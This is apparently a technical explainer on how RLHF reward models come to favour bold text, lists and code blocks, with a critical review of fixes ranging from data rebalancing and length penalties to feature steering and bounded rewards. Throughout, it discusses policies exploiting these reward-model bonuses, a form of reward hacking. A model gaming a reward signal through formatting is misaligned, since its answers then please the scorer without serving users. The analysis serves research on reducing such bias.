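OpenAI could filter out training data that mentioned goblins because few useful answers need to mention them. Useful answers need lists much more often. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data. They compared a reward model trained on the remaining pairs with one trained on all the pairs.

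| | All pairs | Pairs with bold or lists deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Bold win rate | 89.0 | 49.0 |
| List win rate | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| RewardBench Chat | 98.3 | 92.2 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 71.4 | 64.4 |
| RewardBench Safety | 83.1 | 75.5 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 |

RewardBench is a general accuracy benchmark for reward models. The researchers had removed pairs from it where only one answer used bold text or a list, so the lower accuracy doesn't come from losing a formatting cue that happened to match the right answer.

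The 89% for bold is consistent with the estimated 55% in the UltraFeedback labels, because a 55% win rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.19 points, enough to decide most matched pairs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the smaller dataset. The kind of data they deleted may also matter, because the remaining preference data contained no structured answers. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs would separate the two effects, but they don't report such a control.

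They also conclude that deletion doesn't fully remove the bias, citing the 57.5% win rate for bold, but that is only moderate evidence. Nearly the same deletion gave 49.0% in the comparison above, and the average of the two is 53%, which is almost no bias.

A better reason for caution is that optimizing against a reward model can increase formatting even after the preference data is filtered. In best-of-n sampling, the share of answers with bold or lists rose with n under every reward model tested, including the one trained without either pattern. With the reward model biased towards both, bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Filtering can remove a direct bonus for lists, but the reward model may still prefer thorough answers, which often contain lists.

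*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeats the deletion results, including the 89.0% and 92.5% for the undebiased reward model. All 18 figures for its three comparison models match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal, although the paper names Llama 3.1 as its base model and Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3. A new run on a different model would not reproduce every figure exactly, so Li and colleagues almost certainly copied the figures rather than replicating the experiment, which leaves the evidence on deletion coming from a single group.

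### Removing every post with code

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, went further and trained a programming assistant on data without code. They took Python questions about how to use a library from Stack Overflow and removed all questions and answers that contained code blocks, images or links. They didn't want the model to write code because they had no established way to judge it, not because they were trying to prevent reward exploitation.

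The filter left 6,946 training entries, compared with the 100,000 pairs in Hugging Face's StackLLaMA run. It searched for the HTML code tag, which Stack Overflow also uses for function names within sentences, so it probably removed many answers that had no separate code block.

Pairs also became scarce, since only 3,076 questions still had more than one answer. These yielded 1,804 comparisons. To get more, the researchers had their fine-tuned model, which has only 125 million parameters, write 6,872 answers to questions that had just one. They treated the model's answers as worse than the human ones.

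They trained one reward model on these comparisons and another to predict a numerical score derived from users' votes. PPO was stable with the second. With the first, the policy began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences, even though that reward model had reached 95% accuracy on validation data. Much of this accuracy may come from distinguishing human writing from a very small model's, which is easier than judging between two plausible answers.

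Removing code blocks may therefore have prevented repeated backticks, but it didn't prevent degenerate repetition in general. The study has no matching run with code included, so it can't show whether the filter made repetition less likely.

Training only on examples without code leaves the reward model with no preference data about whether code is correct or even relevant. If the policy writes a code block anyway, its score depends on how the reward model extrapolates from prose. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions that involve code, which make up most of what programmers ask.

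### Balancing the pairs that differ

A developer can change only the pairs in which one answer has a code block and the other doesn't. Suppose there are 10,000 such pairs, and the answer with the block wins 7,000 of them. Deleting 4,000 of those 7,000 pairs leaves 3,000 wins for each side. This lowers the win rate of answers with a block from 70% to 50%, and the bonus for a block in the simplified reward model falls from 0.85 to zero.

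Rebalancing usually requires deleting far less data than removing every formatted answer does. Surplus wins, as a share of all pairs, equal the pattern's share among preferred answers minus its share among rejected ones. For lists in UltraFeedback, that is 34.52 − 27.88, or 6.6% of the pairs. For bold it is 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues deleted 57% of a similar selection from the same source.

Developers can keep every pair by giving those on the surplus side less weight in the loss. In the example, weighting each of the 7,000 wins by 3/7 has the same effect on the bonus as deleting the surplus.

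Li and colleagues ran a related experiment with a phrase instead of a format. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into some answers in a preference dataset and varied how often the phrase appeared in the preferred answer. They then measured an ordinary reward model's accuracy on clean test pairs, and again after adding the phrase to every rejected answer. A reward model that scores answers higher for containing the phrase should be less accurate on the second test. The table shows their results when 80% of the training data contained the phrase.

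| Phrase in the preferred answer | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with phrase in rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3 | 90.7 |
| 50% of the time | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| 70% of the time | 86.4 | 79.7 |

At 50%, the phrase made almost no difference. With less contaminated data, the drop at 50% was also small (0.8 and 2.2 points). At 30%, the reward model had learned to penalise the phrase, so adding it to the rejected answers made them easier to reject.

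Li and colleagues inserted the phrase at random, so it was unrelated to answer quality, but real formatting can be related to it. Suppose answers with code blocks win 70% of comparisons only because people who format their code also test it, and the reward model can recognise tested code. The reward model's bonus for the block itself would then be close to zero before any balancing.

Deleting 4,000 wins lowers the bonus by ln(7/3), or 0.85 points, whatever caused those wins, because removing a fraction of the wins at random in logistic regression shifts the constant term and leaves the other weights unchanged. This cancels a bonus of 0.85, but if the bonus was already zero, it becomes −0.85 and the policy learns to avoid code blocks.

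The right target is therefore a bonus of zero, which may not correspond to a win rate of 50%. Developers can train a first reward model on the original data, measure its bonus b with matched pairs, and keep a fraction e^(−b) of the wins, or 67% for a bonus of 0.4. Reward models are more complicated than a logistic regression, so developers need to repeat the matched-pair test after retraining.

Balancing also removes preferences that developers may want to keep. Suppose half of the differing pairs come from programming prompts, where the answer with a code block wins 80% of the time, and half from other prompts, where it wins 60%. The table shows the bonus for code blocks that a reward model would learn in each group if it can tell the two kinds of prompts apart and nothing else explains the wins.

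| | Programming prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Balancing all pairs together | 0.54 | −0.44 |
| Balancing each group separately | 0 | 0 |
| Balancing only the other prompts | 1.39 | 0 |

If users want code blocks when they ask for code, the last option is best. Balancing all pairs together is less precise but keeps the contrast between the groups. Balancing each group separately removes it, so the reward model's score no longer depends on whether a Python program keeps its indentation.

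Patterns also overlap. Answers with lists tend to be longer and contain more bold text, so removing comparisons in which the answer with a list won also changes the balance of length and bold text. After each change, developers should recount every pattern they care about. They can't use this method on patterns they haven't thought to count.

### Adding constructed pairs

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to balance patterns in the preference data without specifying them. It distinguishes qualities that depend on the prompt, such as whether an answer fits the question, from artifacts that depend only on the answer, such as length, bold text or an opening phrase. To separate the two, the method reuses answers written for other prompts.

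For each preference pair, the method draws two more pairs at random from the dataset. This gives six answers, two of which belong to the original prompt. The labels for the new comparisons follow from where the answers came from:

- If one answer belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't, the one that belongs wins, even if people originally rejected it.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

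Each original pair can yield eight new comparisons of the first kind and six ties. Because the method draws the borrowed answers at random, code blocks and all other artifacts, including unnoticed ones, are about equally common on both sides of the new comparisons.

The ties probably account for most of the reduction in format bias. Once a reward model can recognise off-topic answers, training on more comparisons with them changes it little. A tie between two off-topic answers, one with a code block and one without, pushes the bonus for the block directly towards zero. If each original pair comes with six ties, and a code block appears in only one answer equally often among the ties and the original pairs, the overall win rate for answers with the block falls from 70% to 53%, and the bonus falls from 0.85 to 0.11.

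That calculation assumes the same bonus for every answer. A large network could learn to apply the bonus only when an answer fits the prompt. It would then treat off-topic answers as ties but still favour code blocks wherever the policy is likely to use them. This flexibility also lets the method keep a useful preference for code blocks in answers to programming questions, so it is hard to separate that benefit from the loophole.

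The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained with DPO on the new reward model's preferences won 52.49% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.46% with the ordinary reward model. These are large gains in general quality, but the benchmarks don't measure format bias, so a developer who uses this method still needs to run the matched-pair test.

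*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts this approach with CROME, which edits the qualities of a response that should matter and trains the reward model to detect the change. This could help a reward model identify tested code and rely less on code blocks as a substitute.

*OffsetBias* (2024) instead targets specific weaknesses in judge models. Its test set covers six, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow an instruction nested inside the prompt. Adding its data to the training of a Llama 3 8B judge raised the judge's total score on that test set from 66.3% to 85.0%. The judge's score rose from 76.5% to 85.3% in the longer-answer category and from 29.2% to 50.0% in the nested-instruction category.

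None of the six concerns formatting, and the improvement didn't reliably carry over to it. In the matched-pair tests by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model retrained on this data still favoured bold text, and its preference for lists had grown by more than chance would explain. Constructed data can add a format bias while removing another kind of bias, perhaps because its good answers contain more lists. Developers should count patterns in constructed pairs as they would in human ones.

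### Refreshing the labels during training

Even a well-balanced dataset covers answers that models wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, the reward model scores answers that look less and less like those in the dataset. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues collected new human comparisons throughout training. Several newer methods are meant to provide the same benefit with fewer human labels or none.

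Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old labels and change their weights. They pause training at intervals and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x) / (π_ref(y_1|x) · π_ref(y_2|x))

where y_1 and y_2 are its two answers. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, according to a larger reward model. Policies of 1.5 to 6.9 billion parameters also improved.

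Much of the gain may have come from replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, which the researchers also did after each retraining. In a separate set of runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more.

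Even the full weights wouldn't correct a format bias. Suppose the policy has gone from using code blocks in 5% of its answers to 85%. Answers with a block have become 17 times as likely, and answers without one about a sixth as likely. Each pair in which only one answer has a block therefore gets a weight of 2.7, whichever answer won, so the win rate among these pairs stays at 70% and the bonus stays at 0.85.

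In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the reward model itself to label the policy's latest answers. They take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preference pair and update a small part of the reward model on these pairs. Their full system, which also feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, raised a Llama 3 8B policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%.

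The self-made labels accounted for little of the improvement. Without the activations, the win rate rose only to 32.0%, and on Reddit summaries it fell from 75.2% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the fact that such labels only repeat the reward model's existing judgements. They name Markdown formatting as a pattern that policies exploit, but they report win rates and answer lengths, not how much formatting the policies used.

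Self-labelling could amplify a format bias. If eight answers tie on content and only some contain a code block, the highest-scoring answer has a block and the lowest-scoring one doesn't. Answers with a block then win 100% of the new pairs, compared with 70% in the human data, so retraining increases the bonus for code blocks.

Labels from outside the reward model avoid this loop, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that they may not be enough. The policy generates the answers used to retrain the reward model, so it influences what the reward model learns. Ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the reward model as fixed. The policy can therefore shift toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the mistakes. In small simulations, this was especially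 likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

Their remedy adjusts the reward according to how retraining is likely to change it. In its simplest form, the adjustment is the answer's score from the current reward model minus its score from the previous one, multiplied by a coefficient. If the last round of labels lowered the score of answers full of code blocks, the method lowers their reward further, on the assumption that they are still overrated.

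The researchers tested a version for preference pairs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with a frozen Llama model supplying the labels. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the corrected policy made a small gain over the ordinary one, winning 242 comparisons, losing 201 and tying 374. A variant that consulted the labelling model when choosing answers won 440 and lost 256, but it needs far more labels. The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which probably made it more prone to the problem than a fully trainable one.

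Developers who can pay for new labels should check that the new pairs still differ in formatting. If the policy uses a code block in 99% of its answers, only 2% of pairs sampled from it will contain one answer with a block and one without, so even perfect labels will provide almost no information about the bonus for code blocks. Pairing the policy's answers with the reference model's raises that share to about 94%, but nearly every answer with a block then comes from the better-trained model, and the reward model may credit the block for improvements that came from training. The most informative pairs to add contain the same policy answer with and without the block, labelled by people who see both versions.

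## Correcting the reward when the data stay biased

Balancing preference pairs requires access to the data, and many developers have only a reward model that someone else trained. Those with the data can balance only the patterns they thought to count. Developers can still correct the score by subtracting a penalty, training the reward model differently, or editing it after training. Researchers have trained policies against several of these corrected rewards but have rarely counted the formatting in the resulting answers.

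### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every code block:

corrected score = score − c · (number of code blocks)

If matched pairs show a bonus of 0.85 points for having a code block, setting the per-block penalty c to 0.85 cancels the bonus in answers with exactly one block. But instructions for setting up a web server may need a command, a configuration file and a script, each in its own block. If the reward model adds 0.85 once for any answer with code, an answer with these three blocks gains 0.85 points and loses 2.55. The policy then learns to put everything in one block or to write commands in running text.

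The penalty can reverse a correct ranking even when a response contains only one code block. Suppose the reward model correctly scores fenced code 0.5 points above the same code without fences. After the penalty, the version without fences scores higher, and a Python program may lose its indentation. A developer can avoid this by measuring c only on prompts that don't call for code and applying the penalty only to those prompts. This requires a reliable way to identify them.

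Length penalties have the same weakness. At 0.001 points per character, a 3,000-character program loses 3 points whether or not it works. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using PPO with a penalty of 0.001 times the answer's length. The policy scored 60.4% on the programming test HumanEval, against a baseline of 70.1%, and 76.0% on GSM8K, against 83.9%. A second model lost only about a point on HumanEval and gained on GSM8K, so a penalty of this size doesn't always lower scores this much.

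In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida used penalised scores to label answers for DPO. Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 1,968 characters before training, 2,193 after training with the ordinary scores of a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 1,571 after training with the penalised scores. The penalty lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.5% to 40.2% but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, so whether it improved the policy depends on whether win rates should be adjusted for length.

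A penalty can also change behaviour that it doesn't target. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Policies trained without the penalty showed neither change.

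Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the unhedged answers as confident. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work out a fact, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The penalty was severe, since deleting a 25-token sentence earned 2 points.

### Calibration and reversed biases

Post-hoc calibration is a more careful penalty. It uses locally weighted regression to estimate the average score at each answer length, then subtracts that average from the answer's score. Shinoda and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer in the Easy comparisons and the wrong one in the Hard comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent for the reward model FsfairX.

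| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns. After calibration, FsfairX is 20 points less accurate when the right answer is the elaborate one than when it is the plainer one, so its bias has reversed. A higher Hard score is an improvement only if the Easy score stays above it or close to it.

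Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they applied the same calibration to five reward models. On AlpacaEval answers pooled across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so the reward can still create a strong incentive to change answer length when the pooled correlation is near zero.

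### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the reward model's training. They give the reward model two scores, both computed by linear layers on the same network. The quality score r^Q should reflect the content, and the length score r^L should absorb the preference for long answers. The usual preference loss applies to their sum:

−log σ[(r^Q + r^L)_chosen − (r^Q + r^L)_rejected]

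The labels constrain only the sum, so a bonus for length could end up in either score. A second loss determines where it goes:

|ρ(r^Q, L)| − ρ(r^L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, and the second makes the length score correlate with length as strongly as possible. A third loss keeps the weights of the two layers orthogonal. Setting the quality layer to zero would satisfy the last two losses, so ODIN normalises the weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards r^L and uses only r^Q as the reward.

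This reduced the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) from 0.42 to 0.01 on held-out preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by humans. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Chen and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter policies against r^Q, using PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. They compared policies at equal average length because the judge, GPT-4, is also biased toward long answers. Above 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN beat the starting model more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model did, even though the ordinary runs could also use length penalties and reward clipping. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

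A near-zero correlation between score and length did not fully remove the length preference. In the test pairs, people chose the longer answer 66% of the time. ODIN was right in 82.4% of those pairs and in 45.4% of the others, so it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. ODIN computes the correlation over a batch that mixes prompts, so a length preference among answers to the same prompt can remain, as it did under calibration. Subtracting each pair's average from the scores and lengths before computing the correlation would target that preference directly.

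### Extending the second score to bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to formatting. They call the quality score r^A and the format score r^D, and replace the number of tokens with a count of the pattern, such as the number of bold words or list items:

|ρ(r^A, count)| − ρ(r^D, count)

One sentence in their paper gives r^D as the score used for evaluation, which must be a mistake because the loss makes r^D rise with the amount of formatting. A reward model that used r^D alone would favour the formatted answer in nearly every matched pair, but the published win rates are close to 50%. ODIN, which their method follows, also keeps the quality score. A developer who followed that sentence would train a policy to produce as much formatting as possible.

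Every answer has a length, but few contain bold text. If 3% of answers contain any, a batch of 16 has none 61% of the time, which leaves the correlation undefined. If exactly one answer in the batch contains bold text, the correlation depends only on how its quality score compares with the batch average, so the loss pulls that score towards the average. The reward model therefore learns to score excellent answers with bold text too low and terrible ones too high.

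Zhang and colleagues solve this by reordering the data to separate pairs that contain the pattern from pairs that don't. The pattern is then either common in a batch or absent, and they skip the correlation loss for batches without the pattern. The table shows accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench and win rates in matched pairs, all in percent. The coefficient sets the weight of the correlation loss.

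| Correction | Coefficient | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Bold win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| Bold, original order | 0.1 | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 56.0 | – |
| Bold, reordered | 0.1 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 | 54.5 | – |
| Lists, original order | 0.1 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 | – | 57.0 |
| Lists, reordered | 0.1 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 | – | 54.0 |
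| Bold and lists, reordered | 0.2 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 | 50.5 | 53.0 |

Without reordering, correcting for bold text lowered the Chat score by 14 points, while correcting for lists, which are far more common, did not lower it. With reordering, the method removed nearly all of both biases and kept accuracy close to the original or above it. Deleting the formatted pairs had also removed the biases, but it clearly reduced accuracy.

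Like balancing the pairs, the method could over-correct. If answers with code blocks are better on average, their rewards should be higher even when the block itself earns no bonus, so training can bring the correlation to zero only by penalising the block. The matched pairs show no such penalty for bold text or lists, but a developer who applies the method to code blocks should check for one. The developer should also compute the correlation separately for programming prompts, or leave those prompts out of the loss.

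Zhang and colleagues evaluated the corrected reward model on RewardBench and used it to rank existing models by their AlpacaEval answers. Several Llama models fell, with Llama 3 70B losing three places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first. They don't report training a policy against r^A, so they have not shown that the correction limits bold text and lists during reinforcement learning.

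### Removing format information during training

Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a reward model's score rises with the first few bold phrases and then falls as more are added, the correlation may be zero even though the score depends on bold text. Li and colleagues therefore penalise mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. Their method, DIR, attaches a small classifier to the reward model. The classifier uses the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two answers to predict a fact about their style, such as whether the preferred answer is longer.

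Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the classifier learns to guess better. In the second, the reward model learns from the preference labels while reducing

log q(b_i | H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | H_i)

Here H_i is the representation of pair i, b_i is the true fact about the pair, and q is the probability that the classifier assigns to that fact. The average runs over the facts b_j of all pairs in the batch. The difference is large when the classifier assigns the true fact a much higher probability than a randomly chosen one, which means the representation reveals the style. The paper prints this loss with a minus sign, which would make the representation reveal more of the style, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

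Because DIR compares the two answers in a pair, it avoids the problem of pooling different prompts. In the format test, it reduced the win rates to 51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists, about as well as Zhang and colleagues' method. DIR's RewardBench scores were higher in three of four categories, including 80.1% on Chat Hard, but lower on Chat, at 93.0%. The comparison figures come from an older base model, which may explain DIR's higher scores.

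Li and colleagues trained policies with PPO to test the correction for length, but not the one for formatting. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 70.1% on HumanEval and won 54.3% of comparisons against the baseline, with answers of 679 tokens instead of 754. The pooled correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

DIR can also stop the reward model from favouring a code block when a user asks for code, because it removes information about which answer has a block from the representation. The classifier should therefore train only on pairs from prompts where the block makes no difference to quality.

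### Correction without naming a feature

All of these methods need a developer to name the feature. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose one that doesn't. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of strengths θ, gives each strength a weight Φ shared by all answers, and adds up the products:

r = θ_1Φ_1 + θ_2Φ_2 + … + θ_KΦ_K

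Strengths and weights can't be negative. The model treats both as uncertain quantities, and training penalises departures from a prior that favours values near zero. This is meant to make each answer activate only a few factors and to give almost no weight to factors that don't help in general.

This should help with accidental patterns found in a few pairs. It is less likely to remove a bonus for code blocks, because if responses with a feature win 70% of comparisons, that feature predicts the labels well enough to justify its weight.

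The evidence on style fits this concern. In the RM-Bench Hard data, the method reduced the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy rose more on Easy, from 76.4% to 82.9%, than on Hard, where the published averages imply a rise from 33.6% to about 36%. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore widened, so these results provide no evidence that the reward model relies less on style.

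Duan and colleagues trained policies with PPO. GPT-4.1 preferred their Llama 3.1 8B policy to the starting model in 50% of comparisons and preferred the starting model in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and preferred the policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31% of the time.

Their reported gains on other benchmarks, none of which measured formatting, are too large because the averages cover different sets of tests. Their policy's average of 75.0% covers eight tests, while the baseline's 62.8% covers nine, including one on which it scored only 25.4%. Over the same eight tests, the baseline averages 67.5%, so the gain is 7.5 points rather than 12.2. For a second starting model, the gain shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.2.

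### Switching off Markdown features

Several methods from 2026 correct a finished reward model without retraining it. One of them, SteerRM, developed by Sun and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often have a recognisable meaning. Sun and colleagues found one that responds to the double asterisks around bold text, and others that respond to code fences, list markers and headings.

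To find these features, SteerRM runs the reward model on 500 answers in Markdown and the same answers in plain text. It scores each feature by how much more active the feature is on the Markdown version, divided by how much that difference varies between pairs. It selects the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers, sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, which suggests that the network detects the markup early.

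SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with gains between 3.4 and 10.3. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Every model remained much more accurate on Easy than on Hard, so SteerRM reduced the advantage of elaborate answers without reversing it. Part of the remaining gap comes from length, which SteerRM didn't target.

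Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations from every answer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they conclude that sparse features are necessary. The comparison is weaker than it looks because subtracting the same vector from two answers doesn't change the difference between them at that layer, so this correction never directly removed the format signal. Removing only the part of each activation that lies along the format direction would have been a fairer alternative.

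The selected features don't transfer safely between reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features found in a Skywork model to the Tulu reward model, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy dropped from 91.9% to 54.2%. A developer should therefore select features separately for each reward model, which requires an autoencoder trained for that reward model's base model.

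SteerRM reports only benchmark results and does not train a policy against the edited reward. It also switches off the code-fence features for all prompts, including programming prompts, so a developer should run the matched-pair test on those before using it.

### Fixing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM, which works on individual neurons and needs no autoencoder. It measures how each neuron's activation correlates with five features of an answer: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt's wording. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so their activations don't vary between answers.

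The search for the best number of neurons selected 21,500 (1.7% of the total) in a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 1,900 in the larger FsfairX. The smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

Shinoda and colleagues trained policies with DPO on labels from the edited reward models and counted the formatting in the policies' answers. The table shows the average number of double asterisks in Gemma 2 9B's answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. The average was 14.8 before training.

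| Correction | Small reward model | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| Length penalty | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Calibration for length | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| CIRM | 20.1 | 18.4 |

There is little evidence that CIRM corrects for formatting. It barely reduced bold text, although bold text was one of its targets. A plain length penalty reduced it more, at least partly because shorter answers have less text to make bold. CIRM raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four settings, usually by one to three points, so it may have improved the labels in other ways.

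### Editing only the final layer

Liu and colleagues, who built the Arena-StyleConflict benchmark, also developed BiasReducer. It changes only the reward model's last linear layer, whose weights w turn the internal representation h into a score.

BiasReducer first trains a small encoder to measure seven named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and emoji use, from the representation. Natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites provide the training signal. For each attribute, it then calculates C, the direction in which representations tend to move as the attribute increases, and adjusts the weights:

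w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Moving along C no longer changes the score when λ is 1, and changes it half as much as before when λ is 0.5. BiasReducer uses a validation set to choose the λ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy beyond a fixed limit.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the scores and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to a fixed number of edits. Choosing the edits requires answers but no preference labels, and 100 answers per subset usually lead to the same choice as the full dataset.

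Across five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The Arena-StyleConflict gain is hard to interpret because people preferred the shorter answer in every pair, so any change that favours shorter answers raises accuracy there. The final 50.8% is also no better than guessing. Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, which tests a broader range of biases, rose from 67.0% to 73.9%, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

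Liu and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO against an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward and 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. For Llama 3.2 3B, training with the edited reward also produced shorter answers than training with the original, with equal quality. This is good evidence that an edit to the last layer can restrain length during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues didn't count lists, bold text or code blocks in the answers.

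### Bounding the reward

Reward shaping limits how much the bonus can add to a policy's reward, without removing the bonus. The simplest version, reward clipping, lowers every score above c to c and raises every score below −c to −c. In Chen and colleagues' PPO runs, a well-chosen limit raised the win score at response lengths close to the starting model's. With ReMax, a limit of 1 hindered learning because better answers could no longer receive a higher reward.

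Preference As Reward (PAR), proposed in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), uses a smooth limit:

shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the shaped reward is the probability that the new answer would beat the reference answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. Its developers used it to train policies with PPO.

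Suppose every code block adds 0.85 points and an answer without one ties with the reference answer:

| Code blocks | Total bonus | Shaped reward | Gain from one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 6.80 | 0.999 | 0.0006 |

Shaping is well suited to preventing repeated backticks, because additional blocks soon add little reward. It does little about the first block. If the reference model uses a block in 5% of its answers and β is 0.05, the optimal policy with shaping uses one in 74% of its answers. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so this β is comparable to 0.2 without shaping, where the optimal policy used a block in 79% of its answers.

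Bounding the reward also removes the danger from heavy-tailed errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most √(K/2). The policy in the earlier example gained a full point at 0.013 nats by producing a huge error once in a thousand answers. With a bounded reward, no policy at that divergence can gain more than 0.08, and the policy in the example can gain at most 0.001.

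GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo shaping's effect on repetition. If half of a group's answers have eight blocks and the other half have nine, their shaped rewards differ by only 0.0006. After the division, the answers with eight blocks get an advantage of −1 and those with nine get +1, so training encourages the ninth block as strongly as it would without shaping. A developer who combines shaping with GRPO should subtract the group's mean but skip the division.

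If the scores of typical answers to a prompt differ by 10 points, the sigmoid pushes almost every comparison close to 0 or 1, and the policy learns little about which answers are slightly better. Rescaling the scores before applying the sigmoid avoids this.

### Testing a correction on a policy

Removing the bonus for one kind of formatting can make the policy use another kind more. Suppose a reference model writes 80% of its answers in plain text, 10% with code blocks and 10% with headings, and never combines them. The reward model adds 0.85 points for blocks and 0.40 for headings, and β is 0.2. The optimal policy then uses blocks in 82% of its answers and headings in 9%. If a correction removes only the bonus for blocks, blocks fall to 6% of answers, but headings rise to 45%.

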